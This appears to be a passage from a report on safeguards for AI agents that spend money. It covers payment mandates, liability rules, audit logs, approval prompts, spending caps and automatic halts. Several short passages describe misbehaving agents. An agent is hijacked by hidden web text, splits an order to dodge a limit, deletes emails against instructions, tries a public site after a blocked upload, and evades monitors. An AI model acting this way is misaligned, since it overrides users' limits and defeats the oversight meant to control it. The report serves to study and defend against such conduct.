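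In one pilot, Visa works with two business-payment companies, BILL and Billtrust, on real invoices. An agent starts a payment that the buyer has already approved, Billtrust recognises the agent through Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment. The other pilot involved Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and the Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed the euro balance in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades. Kinexys's agent compared each request with a signed mandate and could execute the request, refuse it or pass it to a person.

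Kinexys has finished the first phase, but Daly gives no figures for either pilot on errors, losses or bad requests that the checks caught. The pilots show that a payment can pass through these checks. Outsiders could judge how well the checks protect anyone only if the companies published results from agents that misbehave. Both pilots also involved known businesses with agreed tasks, which Daly considers far from letting agents choose their own vendors and negotiate terms.

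A shop that accepts several kinds of payment would rather not check agents separately for each one. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced in September that they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework that could let card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces recognise each other's agents. Each company would still make its own verification and approval decisions. The work covers payments in Singapore and runs through a platform convened by the country's central bank, according to The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*. Vaughn, in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, objects that the announcement included no specifications, governance or timeline.

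### What the bank can't see

At a banking conference in November, panellists discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) explains that this is difficult because a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

AP2 only partly closes this gap because, to protect shoppers' privacy, it gives each company only the information it needs. The shop receives the mandate about the goods, and the payment companies receive the mandate about the money. If the shopper complains that she asked for a size 8, her bank has only a record of a $92 charge within a $100 budget. To check her complaint, it needs the other mandate from the shop or the agent. The specification states that automatic retrieval would be very useful, but this version doesn't include it or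 set how long anyone must keep the records.

Shops that don't use mandates have less evidence of what an agent was allowed to buy. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop's records show an order from the customer's account, the agent company's records show the instruction, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the person set.

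Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference number, which every company would file with its records. The shop would also check a signed version of the shopper's limits at checkout. A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would direct NIST to find or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

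### Three disputes over one card

Under the card networks' "zero liability" rules, a cardholder generally doesn't pay for unauthorised transactions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, explains that the bank that issued the card usually refunds the customer first, and can then use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately to the merchant. The merchant can defeat the chargeback with sufficient evidence that the customer authorised the payment. Mandates could supply that evidence, which would protect honest shops from false complaints but also make it harder for a shopper to get a refund when her agent gets a purchase wrong.

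Debit cards and bank transfers have different rules. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers. But under the official commentary on its regulations, a customer who gives someone access to an account is liable even when that person exceeds the customer's instructions, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with relatives and co-workers in mind, but it also fits AI agents, so customers could be liable for purchases an agent makes against their instructions.

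Banks have begun to change their terms to make customers responsible for what their AI agents do. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reports that Citi now treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's account as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the agent. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a similar update. These terms may not be enforceable everywhere, because the Act bars agreements that waive consumers' rights under it. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers, according to *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026).

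Suppose first that hidden text on a web page hijacks the shoe-buying agent and sends it to a fraudster's shop. If the shopper's payment mandate names the shops she accepts, the credential provider should refuse to issue a token. If the mandate allows any shop, the fraudster can easily pass the remaining check, because under AP2 the shop itself compares the goods with her conditions. If the agent paid by credit card, she would report the charge as unauthorised and her bank would probably refund her. The bank could then charge the sale back, which would leave the fraudster's bank with the loss if the fraudster had disappeared. If the agent paid by transfer from a Citi account, the bank's terms would put the loss on her, though she could argue that the hijacker never had her permission. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions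 to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

In Luitel's shirt example, the agent misread an instruction. A shop that insisted on a mandate would have turned the agent away, because the customer never signed one for a purchase. Without a mandate, a customer who paid by debit card is in a weak position because they gave the agent access. With a credit card, the dispute would be about whether the agent appeared to have authority to buy. A New York enforcement attorney on the November panel would make the AI provider pay whenever its software exceeds its instructions. That would put the cost on the company best able to fix the agent, but it depends on proving what the instructions were. If the agent had misread the request before drafting a mandate to buy, and the customer had approved the mandate in a hurry, the signed record would support the shop.

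The third dispute is the hardest for the customer to win. In Mastercard's example, the agent buys a child's racket for $290 from the right shop. The purchase is within the limit, the shop delivers what the agent ordered, and nobody commits fraud. The shopper bears the loss unless the shop accepts returns. The retailer whose purchasing agent orders the wrong stock, at under $1,000 an order, is worse off because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers' accounts. The retailer would have to rely on its contracts with its suppliers, its bank and the software vendor.

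### Keeping agents away from the money

Given these uncertainties, a bank can refuse to let agents move money. In October 2026 the three largest US banks to do so were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions but still lets some services read account data with the customer's permission. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, at least until it has settled who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. JPMorgan cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

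Part of the case is technical. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that speakers at an industry conference in June said banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. An agent with a full login can also reach much more money than one purchase requires, including all the money in a savings account, whereas a card token with a $100 budget limits the exposure to $100. Albu adds that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

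The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and an agent could move spare cash to an account paying 3.3% to 5%. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is a reason to doubt that banks will relax the limits as soon as the technical problems are solved, though it doesn't make the safety argument wrong. Citi's read-only access shows that a narrower restriction is possible. A bank could also allow small payments to approved payees and require confirmation for the rest.

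Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits may also push agents towards cryptocurrency. Cloudflare's software for building agents already supports x402, a protocol that lets programs pay each other, typically in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar). Anyone with the secret key to a crypto wallet can spend from it, and a completed transfer has no equivalent of a chargeback. If the shoe-buying agent paid a fraudster this way, the shopper would have to rely on the fraudster to return the money.

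This objection is stronger for some purchases than others. An agent that buys computing power or data from other software can easily switch to stablecoins, but one that buys groceries needs a shop that accepts them. Paying in stablecoins also doesn't rule out mandates, and AP2's developers have published a sample in which an agent uses one with x402. A signed limit can stop some bad payments, but it doesn't give the buyer a way to get a refund. Ordinary shoppers are more likely to bypass these checks by giving the agent their own password than by switching to stablecoins.

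### Who decides which agents are trusted?

Visa and Mastercard each host a directory of the agents registered with them. Lohe and Allen describe a planned Cloudflare setting that would let a shop block most automated traffic but admit every agent in those two directories. A small developer's agent could then be unable to shop at all unless it is listed. The card networks could favour agents that steer customers towards cards, and a large platform that runs a popular agent could demand better terms from shops.

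The companies reply that their standards are open. According to AP2's documentation, the protocol is non-proprietary, and the alternative is a patchwork of closed systems in which a shopper's agent works only with certain shops and small merchants can't afford to support every system. Google has handed further development of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the login-standards body. Mastercard published Verifiable Intent under an open-source licence, and Fourez (2026) says in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that the standard can work on other payment networks.

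This deals with control of the format better than with control of the lists. Anyone can write software that produces a valid AP2 mandate, but the mandate is useful only if shops and banks accept the key that signed it. The joint framework with Ant would help other networks recognise an approved agent, though each would still make its own decisions. Some vetting is necessary, because a list that accepted every agent would offer no protection. A developer that Visa rejected would want to know why and be able to appeal, but an open file format doesn't provide for either.

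## What must be recorded for an agent's conduct to be audited?

An investigator can learn from a mandate what an agent had permission to do. To settle a dispute, the investigator also needs to know what the agent did, and must be able to trust the record even though the company that kept it may be at fault. Software can produce such records cheaply, and cryptography can reveal whether anyone changed them later. It is much harder to show that a record was originally complete and true. Compulsory audits can also fail for simpler reasons. Under a New York City law on hiring software, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and the city rarely checked.

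### Monitoring, logging and auditing

Monitoring means watching an agent while it works, so that someone can step in. Logging means writing down what it does as it happens. An audit usually comes later, when someone uses the log and other evidence to reconstruct events.

Suppose the retailer has a dashboard that shows how many orders its purchasing agent places each minute. A manager might notice a sudden jump and stop the agent. The next day, the dashboard won't help the manager find out which instruction the agent was following or who approved the purchases, but a log might, if the developer chose to record those things.

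Nian and colleagues argue that dashboards are not enough and that blocking bad actions is no more important than auditing them later. If software blocks a legitimate order, someone has to explain why, and if a manager overrides the block, the record should show who did so.

### Five conditions for an audit

According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor's verdict must establish what action was taken and in what context, whether it complied with a rule, who was responsible, and that the evidence is trustworthy. They derive one condition from each part of the verdict and propose ways to measure it.

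| Condition | Main measure | How the retailer's log could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log, and share of the necessary details for each | It mentions an order but omits the goods and the price |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of a task's stages in the log, and how much is missing | It omits an earlier attempt that a spending rule blocked |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that an auditor can check from the log | A rule requires a manager's approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
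| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full chain back to the principal | It names the sub-agent that ordered but not the agent that started it |
| Evidence integrity | A four-level scale, from no protection to signed entries | An employee can edit it without leaving a trace |

A log can meet any four of these requirements and still fail the remaining one. Suppose the agent tries to place an $1,800 order, a $1,000 limit blocks it, and the agent splits the purchase into two orders of $900. An auditor who sees only the two successful orders will conclude that the agent followed the rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the same risk more generally, noting that a series of steps, each with valid permission, can add up to a result that nobody approved.

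Checking a log against a rule can show that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries there are. For example, if a rule requires orders to be approved, a log of orders without an approval field can't show whether the agent followed it. A company therefore has to decide which rules it wants to check before it designs the log.

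This works only for rules that software can test, such as "orders above $1,000 need approval". Nian and colleagues leave open how to check a rule against disclosing anything that might identify a customer. They also don't set a minimum score for a system to count as auditable, because they expect it to depend on the risks of each deployment.

### Evidence from existing tools

Nian and colleagues compared 11 earlier tools and frameworks, judging each by its published description. None met all five conditions. Most neglected the integrity of the evidence and the coverage of a task's stages, and only two offered any protection against undetected changes.

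The researchers relied on three separate studies, each using a tool they had built themselves. They did not measure all five conditions on a working system.

In the first, the researchers scanned the code of six open-source agent projects and got 617 security findings, 269 of which the scanner rated critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The researchers argue that software with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan is only indirect evidence for it. The scanner also raises many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and an automatic review classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plugin design, so the error rate may not apply to the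 other projects, but the 617 findings still need checking before they can be counted as flaws.

The second study tested Aegis, a program that intercepts each action before the agent carries it out. Aegis checks the action against a set of rules, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed record. It blocked all 48 attacks in the test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. This is good evidence that detailed records needn't slow agents down, though the researchers selected the attacks. False alarms could be a bigger problem, since a 1.2% rate would flag about 14 legitimate orders an hour at the retailer's 20 orders a minute. Aegis recorded which software had acted, but not the full chain of agents behind it.

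In the third study, researchers tested what an auditor can recover if the logs are missing. They hid a statistical signal in each agent's text so that someone with the key could later work out which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test that removed all information about the agents' identities, it identified the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time. That is better than the alternatives they tested, but far too unreliable to decide who should pay for a loss. The method also can't determine whether an agent broke a rule.

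Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" to show buyers the gaps. A developer would answer six questions on it, one about each of the five conditions and one about what happens when logs are missing. The retailer could ask for a card before buying a purchasing agent.

### A log that reveals changes

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.

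A toy version uses arithmetic that anyone can check. The first order's code is its amount in dollars. Each later code comes from multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new order's amount, and keeping the last three digits. Suppose the agent spent $954 on the wrong goods in order 3, and an employee later changes the recorded amount to $354.

| Order | Amount | Code in the original log | Correct code after the edit |
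|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $482 | 482 | 482 |
| 2 | $531 | 905 | 905 |
| 3 | $954, edited to $354 | 289 | 689 |
| 4 | $507 | 530 | 330 |
| 5 | $463 | 173 | 773 |

An auditor who repeats the calculation for order 3 gets 689, but the log still contains 289. If the employee corrects that code, the code for order 4 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. With this toy formula, adding exactly $1,000 to an order leaves its code unchanged. Real systems use a much stronger formula, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing its code. They apply it to the whole entry, including the time, the supplier and the approval.

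An employee with full control of the log can still recalculate every code from order 3 onwards. The rewritten log would be consistent, but it would end in 773 instead of 173. The retailer can catch this only if it gave the original final code to an outsider, such as an auditor, before the edit. Digital signatures rank highest on Nian and colleagues' scale because outsiders can check them without relying on the system that made the log. However, a company that controls its own signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again. Signing an old log also doesn't show whether someone altered it before it was signed.

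If the outsider's code matches, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider received the code. The match doesn't prove that the log was complete or that its entries were true when the logging software wrote them. The agent may have placed a sixth order through a supplier's website, where the software couldn't record it. If the agent recorded an approval that the manager never gave, the log will preserve the false entry.

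Independent records can help with both problems. The missing order should appear in the supplier's invoices and the bank's payments, and a manager who signs approvals on a separate device leaves evidence that the agent can't fabricate. But each company holds only some of the records. Nian and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict when none of them has the complete record.

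Even accurate and complete log entries can mislead an auditor. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) examines systems that consistently follow an undeclared rule about when two records refer to the same thing. Under the retailer's policy, correcting a typing error might leave a mandate unchanged, while its software treats every edit as a new mandate and restarts the count of money spent. The agent could then exceed its spending limit without any false entry in the log. Case's method can detect such mismatches, but only in the parts of the system that the operator discloses or the auditor finds.

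Detailed logs also contain personal data, which European privacy law requires companies to keep to a minimum. A company could store a customer's details separately and include only a hash of them in the chain, so that it can delete the details without breaking the links. Nian and colleagues mention hashed summaries but haven't established which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit.

### What secure hardware adds

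Once an auditor has checked that a version of the logging software records every order, hardware attestation provides evidence that the company ran that version. As the program loads, a secure chip computes a hash of the program's code. The auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns the number and the hash, signed with a key that never leaves the chip. The auditor compares the hash with that of the approved program. Because the signed answer includes the auditor's random number, no one can reuse an answer from before the software was replaced.

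This would make it hard for the retailer to switch to a program that omits embarrassing orders. It wouldn't help if the agent could reach suppliers without going through the program, and approved software will still record any false information it receives.

The reliability of attestation also depends on the chip's maker and on who has physical access to the machine. In a 2025 attack called WireTap, academic researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel server processor by attaching inexpensive equipment to the server's memory. A company that runs its agents on its own servers has the easiest access to the attestation hardware, so for a serious dispute, an auditor might prefer logging software that runs on someone else's machines.

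### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works after release. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that develop or sell these systems (providers) and the organizations that use them (deployers) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

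For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, Article 12 lists what logs must contain, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. For other systems, it describes only the purposes that logs must serve, so a provider could reasonably believe that its log serves those purposes and still omit a field that an auditor later needs. The logging articles don't require hash chains or signatures. A six-month retention period may also be too short for harms that emerge slowly, such as misclassified expenses discovered only in the following year's accounts.

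The retailer's purchasing agent would probably fall outside these duties, because buying stock is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The agent's records would then depend mostly on what the retailer negotiated with the vendor.

### Who conducts an outside audit?

A company can audit its own agents, but a customer or court may not trust the result. Regulators can also carry out audits, and so can researchers working from public information. More often, a law requires a company to hire an outside firm. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that lawmakers often don't clearly define what it means to "audit" an AI system. One of its three examples is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo compliance audits.

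To investigate an agent, an auditor needs its logs, its instructions and permissions, and ideally a copy of the system to test. In the retailer's case, the software vendor may control the model and its instructions while the retailer has the order records. An auditor hired by the retailer can't make the vendor cooperate unless the contract or the law provides for it. Employers face the same difficulty with hiring software. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that most employers lease this software, and neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

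Auditors also find it hard to stay independent when the companies they audit choose and pay them. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and one who also sells advice to the company may be reviewing their own work. The Digital Services Act makes platforms pay for their audits but bars auditors who have recently sold them related services and forbids fees that depend on the result. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it.

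### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Its audits compare how the software treats different groups of applicants and don't reconstruct individual decisions, as an investigation into a purchasing agent would. But the law provides several years of evidence about what companies do when they must get an outside audit and publish the results.

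According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, the city enacted its law on automated employment decision tools in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for racial and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

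The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

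About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's, so two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether the law applies to it, and outsiders can't see how it makes hiring decisions. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such software, thinks the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

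The law also gives employers a reason to stay silent. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. An unfavourable audit could help an applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which might cost much more. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise an employer to keep the software's role just below the legal threshold.

### What the audits contained

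For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. This is stronger evidence than the student survey because the researchers also examined the contents of the audits.

The audits often revealed little about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a report might include few or none of the employer's own applicants. It also lets them use artificial test data if there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports included it. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random.

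Missing data was a wider problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where audits disclosed how many people were missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the impact ratios could change. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same racial and sex composition as the others, the figure was 28%. So the audits don't prove widespread discrimination, but they can't rule it out.

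Some auditors nevertheless drew reassuring conclusions. One said that software had "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. Employers may not have published the failures. Either way, the published results make the evidence look more reassuring than it is.

The researchers also struggled to preserve the audits. Employers and auditors often posted a new report at the old one's web address, erasing the previous year's results. One report disappeared before the team could check its data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. The city had no such collection, though one would have been simpler to build than any of the cryptographic systems proposed for agents.

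### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in audits from 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

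Those 32 companies had all published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's review therefore couldn't detect employers that had failed to publish a required audit. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law.

The city relied mainly on complaints from job applicants to find those employers, but applicants may not know that software assessed them. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

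Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the city no power to start investigations without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law did give the city this power, but that the city rarely used it. The city replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and more thorough reviews. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so employers that publish nothing would still face little risk of enforcement.

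Enforcement may become stricter. The law firm WilmerHale's November briefing, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. With more staff, the department could examine how employers actually use their software, which outside researchers can't do. But employers would still be the first to judge whether the law covers them.

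### Quarterly reports on deployed models

AI developers often publish model cards, which describe a model mainly through tests they ran before releasing it. In August 2026 Hadfield and colleagues proposed adding a "model deployment card", a regular report on how the model behaves after release. It could be issued after each financial quarter, with some information public and the rest available only to auditors or regulators.

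The card would cover use by customers and use within the AI company. On customer use, it could report how often people misused the model, how often attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded, and how often the model cheated or oversold something. On internal use, it could report attempts by agents to escape their controls or collude, how long agents worked without supervision, and how many employees had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

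Hadfield and colleagues think developers already have most of this data, and that if one company published a card, others might feel pressure to follow. A government could make the cards compulsory later.

A deployment card could reveal patterns that no single customer can see. If agents built on one model started ordering the wrong goods slightly more often, a retailer might dismiss its losses as bad luck, while the developer could notice the increase across thousands of businesses. The card wouldn't help the retailer determine who was responsible for a particular order, and a problem that began in January might not appear in a report until April.

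Developers would also need to count problems such as collusion and overselling in the same way. Otherwise, a company that looked harder for collusion between its agents could appear more dangerous than one that barely looked. Neither collusion nor overselling has a formula yet, and New York's experience suggests that consistency will be difficult even once they do. Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio with a formula that can't produce a result above 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits.

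## Can a harmful action be stopped or undone in time?

If a guardrail depends on somebody noticing a problem, the loss grows until they do. Limits set in advance avoid this delay, but only for harms that someone anticipated and can measure. Companies can also ask a person to approve each action, but recent experiments suggest that people approve many actions they should refuse. Stock markets have the longest record of dealing with runaway software. Their regulators introduced one safeguard within weeks of a crash, but took ten years to get another working.

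### Reaction time and the size of a loss

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent starts ordering the wrong goods at its usual pace of 20 orders a minute, averaging $500 each. A simple formula gives the amount at risk:

loss = orders per minute × average value × reaction time in minutes

Reaction time runs from the first wrong order to the last, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and waiting for the stop to take effect. If that takes 45 minutes, the agent has committed the retailer to 20 × $500 × 45 = $450,000. If the payment system refuses anything above a preset total of $10,000, the loss cannot exceed $10,000, however long the manager takes to notice.

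| What the retailer has in place | Spent on wrong orders |
|---|---|
| A manager who stops the agent after 45 minutes | $450,000 |
| The same manager, plus a limit of four orders a minute | $90,000 |
| A manager who withdraws permission after 15 minutes, when the agent's token has 10 minutes left | $250,000 |
| An automatic halt after two minutes | $20,000 |
| A preset cap of $10,000 | $10,000 |

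The final loss could be smaller than these figures if suppliers take the goods back, or larger if, for example, the retailer runs out of the products it meant to order and loses customers.

### Caps and rate limits

A cap works only if software outside the agent enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. If the retailer writes "never spend more than $10,000" in the agent's instructions, it is relying on the agent to obey. Its bank or payment software can enforce the cap whatever the agent does, by refusing any order that would exceed it.

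Choosing the size of the cap is harder. The purchasing agent normally spends $10,000 a minute on correct orders, so a $10,000 cap on total spending would block those orders after about a minute. The retailer could instead cap spending on each product at $10,000 a day. That would limit a run of mistaken orders for one product to $10,000, but an error that affected 50 products could still cost $500,000 in a day. Capping each running instance of the agent separately creates a similar problem, because 30 instances could spend $300,000 between them.

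A rate limit reduces the loss per minute and gives people more time to react. It has little effect on errors that accumulate slowly, and it can delay legitimate work on a busy day. Neither tool helps much when a single action does the damage, such as an email that discloses a customer's records.

People are also reluctant to decide in advance what an assistant may do. Yan asked 35 people to set standing rules for an assistant that could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the assistant had to prompt them later for most of the decisions.

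### Do people read approval prompts?

If a person checked every order before the agent placed it, protection would depend on how many bad orders the person caught rather than on reaction time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone is weak evidence of whether users would stop a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

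Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company's figures imply that 110 commands got past both the tester and the software. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. It published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the check, which also lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

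Yan tested people from outside the software industry on more familiar decisions. In a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, an assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the participants had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40% of the time. About a third let the assistant buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and slightly more let it read their private messages. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, as 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%, still high for spending, deletions and access to private data that nobody requested.

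Better permission prompts can help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are approved, so an ordinary prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

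They showed requests like this to 80 volunteers. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of earlier steps and the user's original instruction, they approved 32.5%. With a screen that also explained what those steps would do together, they approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from the information in the log, and the study was too small to establish that the consequence screen was better than the log. The volunteers also rejected harmless requests slightly more often, and a typical decision took 33 seconds with the consequence screen, compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds per order and 20 orders a minute, the retailer would need 11 people reading without a break.

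Many users respond to the burden by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them and uninformative prompts to 31. A prompt might, for instance, ask to run setup.py without showing what the code would do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience. This could reflect justified trust, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, so a system that learns permissions from past approvals could learn the wrong ones.

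People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, though the rejected plans may be unhelpful rather than dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already ask for approval of a whole plan. For the retailer, a manager could approve the day's shopping list and review only the orders that depart from it. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should indicate whether an action is recoverable, which would help users focus on the ones that aren't.

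Detecting a bad action does not prevent it if a person then approves it. In another part of Yan's study, a language model reviewed the actions and correctly referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitor when it could block actions automatically. For one agent, the share of unsafe effects that went ahead fell from 43% to 5%.

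### Automatic halts and withdrawn permission

An automatic halt stops an agent when software detects a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in spending. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that the company uses in its own tests. The software looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

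Ending the task matters because agents often try another route when blocked. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Claude Code's automatic check blocked that attempt. The check returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Stopping a fault in time requires a signal that distinguishes it from ordinary business. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong goods at the usual speed and price, a spending alarm will not go off. An alarm that compared orders with recent sales might catch the error, but it would also go off when the retailer launched a new product. The software that triggers a halt also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code's check with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The check missed 12% of them before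 Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

Using a second AI agent as the supervisor doesn't guarantee better judgement. Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine and later added a second agent as "CEO". Performance improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that when the same system moved to the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

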